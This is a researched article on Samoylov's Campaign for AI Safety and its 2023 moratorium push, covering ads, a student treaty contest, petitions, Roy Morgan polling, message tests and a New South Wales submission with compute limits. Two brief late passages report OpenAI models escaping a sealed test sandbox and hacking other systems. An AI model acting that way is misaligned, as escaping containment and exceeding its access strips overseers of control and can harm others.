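# Nik Samoylov and the Campaign for AI Safety's call for a moratorium on AGI

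## Who Nik Samoylov is and how the campaign sought a moratorium

Nik Samoylov founded Conjointly, a market research company based in Australia, and in 2023 he started the Campaign for AI Safety. The campaign was a small volunteer group that wanted governments to impose a moratorium on the development of more capable artificial intelligence, meaning a legally binding stop, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. It bought radio and billboard advertising, polled the public, petitioned the Australian parliament, advised several governments and offered students prizes for drafting a treaty. Nearly all its recorded activity took place between the end of March and the end of October 2023. Most of the record consists of the campaign's own newsletters and forum posts, so the figures for its money, members and advertising are self-reported.

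Samoylov and his supporters feared that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and that everyone might die as a result. They usually called this "existential risk" or "x-risk". They mostly meant human extinction, though the term also covers permanent catastrophes that leave survivors. People in the field distinguish capabilities research, which makes AI able to do more, from alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what people want. A moratorium would halt capabilities research so that alignment research could catch up.

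### A market researcher changes his mind

Conjointly says it began in 2016 as a simple online tool for conjoint analysis, and it still lists Samoylov as its founder. In conjoint analysis, a researcher shows people versions of a product with different features and prices, records which ones they choose, and works out statistically what drove the choice. Specialists normally did this work with dedicated software, and Samoylov's tool automated it. Startup Daily's *Online platform Conjoint.ly is looking to automate conjoint analysis in market research* (2017) also names Ujwal Kayande, then director of the Centre for Business Analytics at Melbourne Business School, as a founder. According to Daily Research News Online's *Aus Start-Up Automates Conjoint and Discrete Choice* (2017), Samoylov had spent three years as a tutor and research assistant at the Australian National University, then three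 and a half years at the consultancy Bain & Company.

AI was part of the pitch from the beginning. Samoylov told Startup Daily that AI would automate more and more management methods, including market research, and that he and Kayande wanted to contribute to the trend. But around the time he started the campaign, he wrote that he had "lived happily believing AGI was just nonsense" until a couple of weeks earlier. He called the change a rude shock and did not say what had caused it.

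Others were alarmed too. In late March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long argued that AI smarter than people would probably kill them, declined to sign. In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, dated 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. A question about his argument drew laughter at a White House press conference.

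Samoylov took that laughter as a sign of how far public debate was from sensible caution. He responded with a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed AI risk for years. He began the post, *Campaign for AI Safety*, by agreeing in general with Yudkowsky, and proposed a campaign to make the public aware of the danger. "So far, it's just me and my wife," he wrote, and he asked for people who knew advertising, law, politics or accounting, or who could build a website. He offered to coordinate, and admitted that he did not yet know how the campaign would run or in which countries. Another LessWrong discussion linked to *Campaign for AI Safety* on 1 April 2023, so the campaign began within days of Yudkowsky's article.

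A second public document followed in May, with much better-known signatories. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gathered signatures from the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its single sentence called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Columbia Journalism Review explained that the signatories kept it to 22 words because they disagreed about what the threat looked like and how to stop it, so the statement proposed no remedy. When Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promised soon afterwards to look into existential risk, the Campaign for AI Safety congratulated the Center and urged its own readers to "go all the way to a moratorium".

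### What the campaign asked for

Samoylov never settled on one wording for his demand, and the versions differ in what they would have stopped and for how long. His founding post called for a radical slowing of AI capability advancement. In the comments he went further, saying it would be best to shut down progress on new capabilities "indefinitely" and that he did not see that happening without the force of law. An early newsletter from the Campaign for AI Safety called for "a moratorium on AI capability advancement". Read literally, that covers any gain in what AI can do, whether from a huge computing centre or a clever change to a small program, and it has no end date.

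The brief for the campaign's student treaty competition was more specific and harsher. It was inspired by Yudkowsky's article and described a stop to "large-scale" capabilities research and development, but its detailed provisions also covered smaller projects. They would have forbidden anyone to train a model, or a combination of models, with more than 500 million parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. One reader of the announcement pointed out that this is smaller than GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. The treaty would also have required states to shut down large clusters of AI chips, ban the use of quantum computers in AI and make it a crime to develop AGI. It was to stay in force until there was universal agreement that resuming the work was safe and ethical, a condition that, taken strictly, would let a single objector prolong the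 stop indefinitely.

Elsewhere the campaign asked for a ban on "dangerous AI", the scope of which would depend on how a law defined danger. Samoylov and a few volunteers also prepared a policy document as the campaign's list of demands, with the still milder title "Strong and appropriate regulation of advanced AI to protect humanity". He aimed it at policy-makers in Australia and the United States, and when he announced it he did not say how long any stop should last. He doubted that it was the last version, and in late October 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) was still revising it. At that time the campaign was also using billboards in London to ask for "a pause on AI scaling", meaning a pause in building ever larger models with ever more computing power.

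Some of this variety is to be expected from a campaign that was testing its language as it went. It was still a drawback, because a Londoner could agree with the billboard and consistently reject the treaty brief, under which almost none of the language models then in public use would have been legal to train.

### Advertising on a small budget

The early newsletter gives the best picture of the campaign's size. Samoylov wrote that the campaign's account held $2,073.24 (he did not name the currency), which was less than a week's running costs. Two radio stations in Cairns, in northern Queensland, were airing a test advertisement that month. Samoylov had already noticed that people who tuned in halfway through could not tell what it was about, so the script needed to mention AI in several places. He was also testing billboard designs in surveys and planned a handbook on how to talk about extinction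 risk and a moratorium.

The same newsletter announced AGI Moratorium HQ, a group on the chat service Slack with more than 160 members "doing different things". Samoylov did not say who ran it. The figure counts people who had joined the chat group, which is a low bar for membership of a campaign. One reader found that the invitation link admitted only people with an email address at an effective altruism group in Maastricht.

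By about the start of June 2023, the campaign had put up new billboards, for the time being only in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. A supporter, Dee Kathuria, supplied the wording and the design formats. The Campaign for AI Safety asked for donations to reach other cities but did not publish the number of billboards, their cost or how many people saw them, so there is no way to judge what they achieved. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported in August that it had only AUD 37.33 in the bank on 30 June, the end of the Australian financial year. It promised that billboards and audio advertisements would return in short bursts. In October it put up billboards in London, timed for the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It described them as small in scale and pointed readers to a bigger effort in the city by another group, Control AI.

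### A treaty drafted by students

The campaign's most ambitious project of its own was the competition whose brief appears above. *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023), posted on LessWrong on 28 April, invited students of law, philosophy and related subjects to write a treaty of no more than ten pages by 15 July. The first, second and third prizes were AUD 4,000, AUD 1,000 and AUD 500.

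Six lawyers and legal scholars agreed to judge the entries. John Zeleznikow was a law professor at La Trobe University, Neville Rochow was a barrister and adjunct at the University of Adelaide, Guzyal Hill was a senior lecturer at Charles Darwin University, and José-Miguel Bello Villarino was a research fellow at the University of Sydney. Udomo Ali came from the University of Benin in Nigeria, and Raymond Sun practised technology law at Herbert Smith Freehills. It was a respectable panel for a group a few months old with almost no money. The campaign also got the competition into the *Harvard Crimson*'s newsletter and onto the legal news site *Above the Law*.

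In August the campaign announced that Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee had won as a team, with Ketan Aggarwal and Kanishk Kumar Singh in second place. It put the entries on its website, free of copyright, but did not say in the announcement what the winning treaty provided or why the judges preferred it. It is also unclear who paid for the prizes. They totalled AUD 5,500, and two weeks before the deadline the campaign had less than AUD 40. New donations or Samoylov himself may have covered the difference, but only paying members could see the accounts.

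Professional researchers have since taken up the same exercise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while leaving people access to current, safe applications. The student brief had no provision for such access, and this omission would have made any treaty that followed the brief much harder for a government to sign.

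### Petitions, and protests that others organised

Samoylov's newsletters carried a lot of news about street protests. PauseAI, a separate group that campaigns for an international pause, organized almost all of them. It lists among its events the protest at Microsoft's office in Brussels on 23 May 2023, several in London that summer, one in the Netherlands on 11 August and an international day of protest on 21 October. The Campaign for AI Safety advertised these events, thanked the people who went and passed on the press coverage.

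The protest closest to home was in Melbourne on 16 June 2023, when activists gathered outside the convention centre where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due to speak. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (Khoo and Samoylov, 2023) named Michael Huang as the organiser. Jolyn Khoo wrote several of the updates with Samoylov. The campaign and PauseAI overlapped, since PauseAI (2023) directed people who wanted to discuss the Melbourne protest to both the AGI Moratorium Slack and its own chat server. But neither the campaign's updates nor PauseAI's list names Samoylov as the organiser of any protest.

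Greg Colbourn, not Samoylov, wrote the British petition that the campaign promoted. *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology* (Colbourn, 2023) asked the British government to pursue a worldwide moratorium until research on safety and alignment "catches up". This condition was looser than the universal agreement in the student brief, though Colbourn gave no test for when research would have caught up. The petition was open from 28 June to 28 December 2023. It had 38 signatures in early August and 48 in late October, although successive campaign updates mentioned it. The final count on the UK Parliament site was 145, far below the 10,000 signatures that require a government response.

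Samoylov's own petition, EN5163, went to the Australian House of Representatives. On 29 June 2023, when it had 53 signatures, Khoo and Samoylov described it as "gaining momentum". Australian rules did not require a large number of signatures. The House received the petition on 31 July and passed it to Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science. The Campaign for AI Safety said he had 90 days to reply, a period that ended on 29 October. The campaign's late October update did not mention a reply, and its progress reports do not include the petition's full text or final signature count.

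Two years later PauseAI's Australian branch also petitioned parliament. Its petition, EN7777, was open for 30 days in September 2025 and collected 168 signatures, roughly three times the last known figure for Samoylov's petition but still very few for a national parliament. PauseAI records that the minister gave an official response. The branch had changed the demand, asking first for a law requiring all future frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to pass rigorous independent safety evaluations. Its second request was for Australia to press for a treaty to pause frontier development until global safety mechanisms were in place. A government could grant the first request without the second, and without waiting for any other country.

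### Whether mass outreach could do harm

Some of the people most worried about AI were uneasy about the campaign from the first day. In comments on the founding post, several readers urged Samoylov to consult widely before he acted. One warned of the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many people could each take a risky step alone and the one who most overrates its benefits takes it. Another warned that well-meant demands can misfire. If a campaign asks governments to fund alignment research, the money may go to people who merely relabel their existing work. If it objects to small groups of researchers making the critical decisions, the decisions may pass to politicians who understand less. Samoylov thanked the commenters and agreed to consult, but he still believed that nobody would solve alignment soon and that politics was unavoidable.

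The argument intensified when a supporter reposted the campaign's early newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The supporter wrote in a preface that the question of whether anyone should be doing mass outreach on AI safety "is over. It is happening." One commenter found this hostile and saw "a decent chance" that people could accidentally do significant harm to future efforts, because policy and advocacy are complicated in any field. The commenter had also spoken to Samoylov, thought some of his work was great, and was especially keen on his testing of narratives.

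Colbourn replied that he felt much as the supporter did. "Analysis paralysis here could actually be lethal," he wrote. He thought people had only a few months to get a pause in place if they wanted a high (90%) chance of survival. He pointed out that companies were already building with H100s, the chips Nvidia then sold for training large AI models.

The supporter was wrong on the narrow point. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the Campaign for AI Safety newsletter observed that people who have started something can stop, and that the existence of some outreach does not settle whether anyone should put more money into it. The disagreement between Colbourn and the commenter is harder to resolve because it depends on how soon AGI would arrive. If AGI was a few months or a year away, there would be no later efforts to protect and caution would achieve nothing. If it was further off, a clumsy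 campaign could use up goodwill that a better one would need. Colbourn did not explain how he arrived at his 90% or his few months. Those months passed without a pause, but this does not refute him, since his claim was about the odds of survival rather than a date of death. The commenter did not name any particular harm that the radio advertisement or the billboards might do.

In October 2023 the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt published a critical account of the Campaign for AI Safety's message tests. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, she accused the campaign and similar groups of tuning their wording to spread fear and win regulation. The campaign replied that she had cherry-picked screenshots from its website, and added that thanks to her more people now knew about its work. The episode shows that outreach could attract hostile attention, but not that this attention harmed anyone else's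 efforts.

### After October 2023

The campaign's updates stop in late October 2023, with the London billboards up and more protests planned for the summit. The group seems not to have announced that it was ending, and it may have continued quietly for some time. No later statement by Samoylov about a moratorium has come to light. He stayed at Conjointly, which now claims more than 10,000 research projects and staff on five continents.

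PauseAI took over much of this work. It says it has spent $600,000 in total since 2023, which it considers remarkably little, and claims an organised presence in more than 15 countries. In Australia, its volunteers held a book launch in Canberra in October 2025 at which two members of the territory's assembly read aloud from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The group says they also helped persuade five politicians to sign a statement on superintelligence that December. In February 2026 it joined groups in 14 other countries in a 2,000-signature petition to the AI summit in India.

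Some of the people who build frontier AI have also moved partway toward Samoylov's position. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sealed-off test environment, more than 1,100 people working at the leading AI developers put their names to an open letter addressed to the US government (Fortune, 2026). The chief scientist of OpenAI and some of Anthropic's co-founders were among them. The signatories asked for government support for tools to allow "deliberately pacing" AI development, which is much less than the indefinite shutdown Samoylov called for in the spring of 2023.

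## The campaign's polls and message tests

Samoylov ran surveys for a living. In 2023 the campaign commissioned an opinion poll to find out what Australians already thought about AI, and ran smaller surveys to test which words about AI would alarm people without putting them off. The poll is much better documented. Khoo and Samoylov told supporters that the campaign had commissioned it from Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company. Roy Morgan surveyed 1,481 people aged 16 and over by text message between 9 and 11 August 2023.

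### What Roy Morgan asked and found

Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence creates more problems than it solves* (2023) lists all the questions. Half the sample had to agree or disagree with the statement "Overall, artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems than it solves". The other half was given the opposite statement, that AI solves more problems than it creates. Respondents then explained their answer in their own words. The last question was whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades".

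Pollsters split a question this way because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose 57% of people really lean towards "more problems", and this habit adds five points to "agree" in either version. In the first half of the sample, 62% would agree that AI creates more problems. In the second, 48% would agree that it solves more, leaving 52% on the pessimistic side. The two halves average 57%, so the habit cancels out. The split also helps with people who think AI's problems and benefits are about equal. They had no option that matched their view and should have disagreed with whichever statement they saw, which puts roughly half of them on each side. Roy Morgan published only the combined figure, so the size of either effect is unknown.

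In the combined results, 57% chose more problems and 43% chose more solutions. Pessimism was more common among women (62%) than men (52%), and among people over 50 (about 65%) than those under 35 (51%). Job losses were the most common reason for pessimism, followed by the need for regulation and the ease of misusing AI. HR Leader's *20% of Aussies believe AI could lead to our extinction* put job losses at 15% and the need for regulation at 13%. These are apparently shares of the pessimists rather than of everyone, in which case fewer than one in ten Australians mentioned jobs. None of the nine pessimistic comments that Roy Morgan printed mentioned extinction.

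On the extinction question, 20% said yes and 80% said no. Among the 57% who thought AI creates more problems, 28% said yes, compared with 10% of the rest. So roughly four in five of those who saw a risk of extinction were pessimists about AI in general. But 72% of the pessimists saw no such risk and must have had other concerns about AI.

### How far to trust the numbers

For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. With 1,481 respondents, this is about 2.5 percentage points either way for the 57% and 2 points for the 20%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because Roy Morgan weighted the results, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matched the population. Before weighting, 903 respondents (61%) took the pessimistic side. Weighting lowered this to 57%, a change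 larger than the margin of error. Weighting by age or region also cannot fully correct the results if people who answer a text message about AI have stronger views on it than people who don't.

Results for small groups are much less reliable. The most striking regional result was that 37% of Tasmanians saw a risk of extinction, compared with 20% of people nationally. Roy Morgan did not publish the number of Tasmanians in the sample, but the state has about 2% of Australia's population, which suggests around 30 people. The margin of error for a group that size is about 17 points, so the true figure could easily have been close to the national one. When a pollster reports many subgroups, the most extreme result is also likely to be partly due to chance. Two years later Tasmania had the lowest figure of any state, at 15%. The ten-point gap between women and men is much more reliable, since each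 group probably had around 700 members.

### What Samoylov concluded

In a statement in Roy Morgan's press release, Samoylov said that most Australians were pessimistic about AI, "especially when it comes to job security and opportunities for misuse", which is a fair summary of the findings. He also said the poll suggested people wanted government regulation. The evidence for that is weaker, because Roy Morgan never asked about regulation. Some respondents raised it themselves, perhaps 7% of the whole sample if HR Leader's percentage is right. Many more might have said yes if asked directly, but Samoylov had no poll result showing that.

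He then said that one in five Australians anticipated the risk of extinction and that the government had no time to delay "banning the development of dangerous AI". The poll doesn't directly support the call for a ban, since it had no question about a ban, a pause or a moratorium. A respondent who saw a risk of extinction could still oppose a ban, perhaps because the risk seemed tiny or the ban unworkable, and one who dismissed extinction could want AI stopped to protect jobs.

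The 20% figure also doesn't measure how likely respondents thought extinction was. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand and someone who expected everyone to die could both truthfully say that AI presents a risk. Samoylov's phrase, "anticipates the risk", stayed fairly close to the question. In the trade press, B&T's *57% Of Aussies Think AI Creates More Problems Than It Solves* was less careful, adding in its headline that 20% "Think It'll Lead To Human Extinction!", a far stronger belief than the one Roy Morgan measured. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, since respondents reached the extinction question just after explaining what they thought was good or bad about AI.

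### Different questions, different answers

American surveys from the same year show how much people's answers depend on the wording of the question. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 US adults online. It estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In a YouGov poll from about the same time, which set no time limit, 44% called it very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

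People agreed more when asked about priorities. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie E and Moss (2023) polled Americans in June on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Those who disagreed most often explained that other problems mattered more. These results are all compatible, since a person can think extinction from AI unlikely, rank nuclear war well above it and still want governments to work on both.

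Even when surveys asked for a number, the answers varied widely. By September 2023 the research group AI Impacts had collected about 28 high-quality American surveys from that year. Its *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reported a median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 of 1% in one survey and 15% in another. AI Impacts argued that people's real estimate, if they had one, must be much lower than 15%, because they considered several other dangers greater. Rethink Priorities had a similar worry about "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot because they were asked.

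Answers to the broader question of whether AI does more harm than good varied just as much. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% expecting more harm. Rethink Priorities had offered more answer options, and Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots. Because results differ this much between polls, Roy Morgan's 57% is more useful for comparison with later answers to the same question than as a measure of how many Australians are against AI.

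### The 2025 repeat

Roy Morgan asked 3,543 Australians the same questions in early October 2025. Its release, *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), reported that the share holding that view had risen from 57% to 65%, and the share who saw a risk of extinction within two decades from 20% to 25%. This time the release did not mention the campaign.

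Both increases are probably real, although the 2023 poll sampled people aged 18 and over, while the earlier one started at 16. People aged 16 and 17 make up only about 3% of Australians over 15, so leaving them out could not have moved either figure by more than about three points, even if they had all given the same answer. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the margin of error on the change for samples of these sizes is about 3 points for the first question and 2.5 for the second.

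The reasons for pessimism had changed more than the totals. Pessimists now most often mentioned the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%), followed by inaccurate answers (19%), environmental damage (18%) and misinformation (17%). Job losses had dropped to fifth place, though their share (14%) was almost the same as in 2023. Several of the complaints that overtook them are about things people notice by using AI or seeing its output. Fear of extinction had also shifted towards younger people. It was above average among those aged 50 to 64 in 2023 (25%) and highest among those aged 25 to 34 in 2025 (32%).

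Roy Morgan added a question about whether AI creates more problems "for you personally", and 61% said it did, compared with 65% who said so about AI overall.

Other Australian polls give quite different levels of concern. *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*, by Lyons-Jones, reports that 64% of respondents to the 2026 Lowy Institute Poll said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, 12 points more than in 2024. The Safe AI Campaign, a later Australian group not to be confused with Samoylov's, put a similar question to 2,010 adults in January 2026 and got 46%, the same as the previous August. One likely reason for the gap is that 21% of respondents in the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) said they were unsure, whereas the Lowy figures leave room for only about 2%. The same survey also shows how prompted and spontaneous fears differ.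 When an open question asked for the biggest risk of AI, 10% named loss of control or misaligned AI. When a list of risks included AI becoming conscious and escaping human control, 68% said they were very or moderately concerned about it.

### Polls that did ask about stopping AI

American pollsters had been asking about a pause since the open letter of March 2023. YouGov found between 58% and 61% in favour of pausing some kinds of AI development, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders supported a pause and others opposed it, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, used the wording closest to Samoylov's demand. Its poll with YouGov found 49% in favour of "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% against. AI Impacts concluded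 from that year's surveys that most people backed a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. The campaign could have used these results if it noted that the respondents were American. But Rethink Priorities thought that "more extreme stances" might have little mass appeal because people also expected a lot of good from AI.

Support looks higher in more recent polls. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute advocates such a pause, and it gave participants short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Making the pause conditional on proof of safety also makes the proposal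 easy to accept, because people can agree to it whether they believe a few months of testing would provide that proof or that it will never come.

In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% were in favour and 25% against, with support from 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The site paraphrased the poll question. Voters gave a single answer covering both measures, so the poll did not measure support for either one alone.

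These figures come from the United States, and Roy Morgan's two polls don't show whether Australians would answer the same way. The Safe AI Campaign asked Australians about rules rather than a pause. Given three choices, 36% wanted strict rules "even if it slows innovation", 53% wanted a balanced approach and 5% wanted minimal rules. When those who chose the balanced approach had to say which way they leaned, the total for strict rules rose to 69%, so an advocate could quote either figure from the same respondents.

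### Looking for words that work

Pollsters try to keep their wording from influencing the answers, while message testers vary the wording to see which version influences people most. In the Campaign for AI Safety's early newsletter, Samoylov said openly that he was looking for "narratives that can convince people" of the need for a moratorium, and he invited readers to contribute their own for testing.

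In its best-described test, the campaign compared names for the kind of AI it feared. Samoylov's surveys rated each phrase by how far people agreed with a message that used it and how much concern the message raised. He tried alternatives to "God-like AI" because an earlier round had found that it was poorly received, especially by older people. The Campaign for AI Safety reported around the start of June 2023 that "superintelligent AI species" and "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" won more agreement but raised less concern. The reverse was true of "uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI". No phrase of similar meaning beat "godlike AI" on both measures, and the campaign kept it as "a decent working term", especially for younger audiences.

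This trade-off is to be expected, because mild statements claim little and are easy to accept, while "killer AI" contains an accusation that a sceptical reader will want to dispute. But the test cannot show that "godlike AI" was the best choice. "Killer AI" scored highest on concern and "superintelligent AI species" on agreement, so the choice depends on whether a campaigner would rather frighten a few people or persuade many. The campaign did not say how it weighed the two. Its update also gave no sample sizes or scores, so there is no way to tell whether a reported difference, such as "godlike" doing better than "God-like", was a real preference or noise. Even a high score would not have meant support for a moratorium, since people can agree that AI could become godlike without wanting to stop it.

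Even less is known about the other surveys. Samoylov pointed readers to results from the billboard tests, but his newsletter included none of them. The campaign also ran a "USA AI x-risk perception tracker", which repeated questions over time to detect changes in opinion. After the second wave, on 27 and 28 August 2023, Khoo and Samoylov reported that the perception of existential risk had held steady. More Americans seemed to agree that AGI would come soon and that advanced AI would be incorrigible, meaning it would resist attempts to correct it or shut it down. They gave no percentages or sample size in the text of the update, and two waves are too few to establish a trend.

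Weiss-Blatt's charge of fear-mongering was partly right about the message tests, because concern was one of the two things they measured. The Roy Morgan poll's questions, however, did not mention godlike or killer AI, and their split wording guarded against a loaded answer.

Later message tests raise a more practical doubt about whether extinction was the right subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 respondents in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in imagining exponential growth. Samoylov had a hint of this result in August 2023, when Roy Morgan's respondents talked about jobs and misuse, and he put job security first in his statement to the press. The phrases in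 his published test, however, were all names for a future superhuman AI.

*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the American message-research firm Engagious, sets out a message that starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then turns to the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox and hacked others, and only afterwards to catastrophe. The firm's earlier research had suggested that people needed a real example of harm before they found catastrophic risk plausible, and Samoylov had no comparable incident to cite in 2023. The message ends with a list of demands that includes government testing, incident reports, export controls on chips and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, but not a moratorium.

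## The New South Wales submission and other advice to governments

A law imposing a moratorium has to define what it forbids, whom it binds and how breaches would be detected. The campaign came closest to answering these questions in its advice to the parliament of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state. The Campaign for AI Safety's *Submission* (2023), which reached parliament on 19 October, made eight main recommendations. Only the last would have required the state to stop any AI development. It called for a ban on developing increasingly powerful general-purpose AI, meaning AI that people can use for many different tasks, such as a large language model.

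Parliament had set up its inquiry into AI in June 2023. Jeremy Buckingham MP, the Legalise Cannabis party member who chaired it, announced the inquiry in *Will AI end the human race?*, which cited the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of AI companies had signed the month before. The campaign responded with a short paper on copyright, which parliament received on 2 July and published as submission number 1. The October document supplemented that paper.

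The campaign was more guarded than the chair. Its October text did not include the word "extinction" and began by acknowledging that AI has improved people's lives overall. The campaign quoted the Roy Morgan poll on job losses and misuse but left out the one in five who saw a risk of extinction. In July it had described itself as wanting "a stop on the advancement of AI capabilities", but by October it said it wanted to stop only "certain" capabilities.

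Neither document names Samoylov or anyone else as its author. The Campaign for AI Safety credited some of its liability proposals to Atanaan Ilango and Benjamin Koh of Shine Lawyers, who had written a separate submission to the national government in July.

### What a state could do

The Campaign for AI Safety acknowledged that Australia's national government, the Commonwealth, makes most of the laws that affect AI, and thought national regulation would probably protect New South Wales residents best. It had already answered a national consultation in August 2023, asking the Commonwealth to update existing laws, create new bodies for risks specific to AI, and regulate development and use separately according to risk. It also asked for a national ban on developing or using highly advanced AI that was "uninterpretable, agentic" and showed signs of dangerous capabilities. Uninterpretable AI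 makes decisions that people cannot explain, and by "agentic" the campaign meant AI that acts without a human in the loop. It is unclear whether the ban would cover only systems with all three features or any system with one of them.

For its New South Wales submission, the campaign looked for powers that the state already held. A state government can decide what its own agencies buy and use, discipline its public servants, direct its research grants and amend its consumer law. The levels of government share responsibility for critical infrastructure, such as dams and the electricity grid. In August the campaign asked the Commonwealth to keep general-purpose AI and anything based on deep learning out of such infrastructure indefinitely. In October it asked the state for a similar prohibition, arguing that a single malfunction might cause people to lose control of an essential service.

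### A ban on building beyond GPT-4

The development ban in New South Wales would have covered any AI "more powerful than GPT-4", then the most capable model on the market. This was much less strict than the campaign's student treaty brief of April, six months earlier, which would have outlawed even models smaller than GPT-2.

To enforce the ban, the Campaign for AI Safety proposed that the state monitor the electricity use of data centres. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report large computing jobs. Companies that broke the rules would face fines set as a percentage of worldwide turnover, and their directors and employees could face criminal charges. The measures fit together reasonably well, since an inspector can estimate from electricity use how much computing a site does but not what it is for, and the customer records could help to fill that gap.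 But the campaign did not define "more powerful". It gave no compute figure for GPT-4 and no test on which a new model would have to score lower, so a developer could not have known in advance whether a project was legal.

A developer could also have trained the model somewhere else. The campaign acknowledged that nearly all development of sophisticated general-purpose models took place outside Australia, and that the ban would therefore have had little effect in New South Wales. It still wanted the ban, both to respond to warnings from AI scientists and companies and because people can copy a powerful model once it exists. The second reason weakens the case for a state acting alone, since a model built in California can be copied to Sydney. The state could still have provided a working example for larger jurisdictions while giving up very little.

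### The compute limit on government use

The campaign wanted a much stricter rule for the state's own agencies. It proposed barring them from using any AI more capable than OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4, and chose GPT-3 as the first benchmark because it had been around since 2020. In practice, the campaign said, this would ban them from using models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which it described as approximately the amount used for the original GPT-3. It took the figure from another group's proposals, those of Stop AGI.

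FLOP here means the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, a quantity also called training compute. It is a rough proxy for what the model can do. The usual estimate for a language model like GPT-3 is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

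6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³

OpenAI's figure is almost the same. GPT-3, which the campaign had picked as its benchmark, therefore used about three times as much compute as the limit allowed. On the same 300 billion tokens, the largest permitted model would have had about 56 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size. "Approximately" is fair in a discussion of orders of magnitude, but an agency applying a ban on "more than 10²³" would have had to reject GPT-3.

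A limit of 10²⁴ would have fixed this mistake and still excluded GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵, more than sixty times GPT-3's. In its first sentence on the subject, the campaign seemed to require a single limit at the level of both models, which is impossible.

The campaign also told the committee that the limit would not disrupt business, because the vast majority of technologies fell below it, "including most-used APIs from OpenAI". (An API lets other software use a model.) The first part is plausible if "technologies" includes spam filters and the software that finds cracks in bridges, which the campaign gave as an example of useful government AI. The part about OpenAI is doubtful. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-3.5 either, but the full-sized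 GPT-3 was already over the limit, so any version made by training it further was too, and only a much smaller model could have fallen below it.

In an appendix to the submission, the Campaign for AI Safety drafted rules for public servants who use ChatGPT and Google's Bard. It considered these tools helpful if people kept sensitive information out of them and checked the results. The rules barred staff from using such tools for automated decisions and required them to use software with transparent training data when drafting laws or policies. A public servant who broke the rules could lose their job. The rules are sensible, but an agency that obeyed the compute limit would have had no use for most of them, because its staff could not have used ChatGPT running on GPT-4.

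The campaign saw a different weakness in its compute limit. Better algorithms and data might one day produce more powerful AI with less compute, and such a model would fall below any fixed limit. The campaign proposed letting the responsible minister ban particular technologies "as and when they are identified as dangerous". A minister can act faster than a parliament, but the campaign did not say who would identify the danger, what evidence the minister would need or whether a company could appeal.

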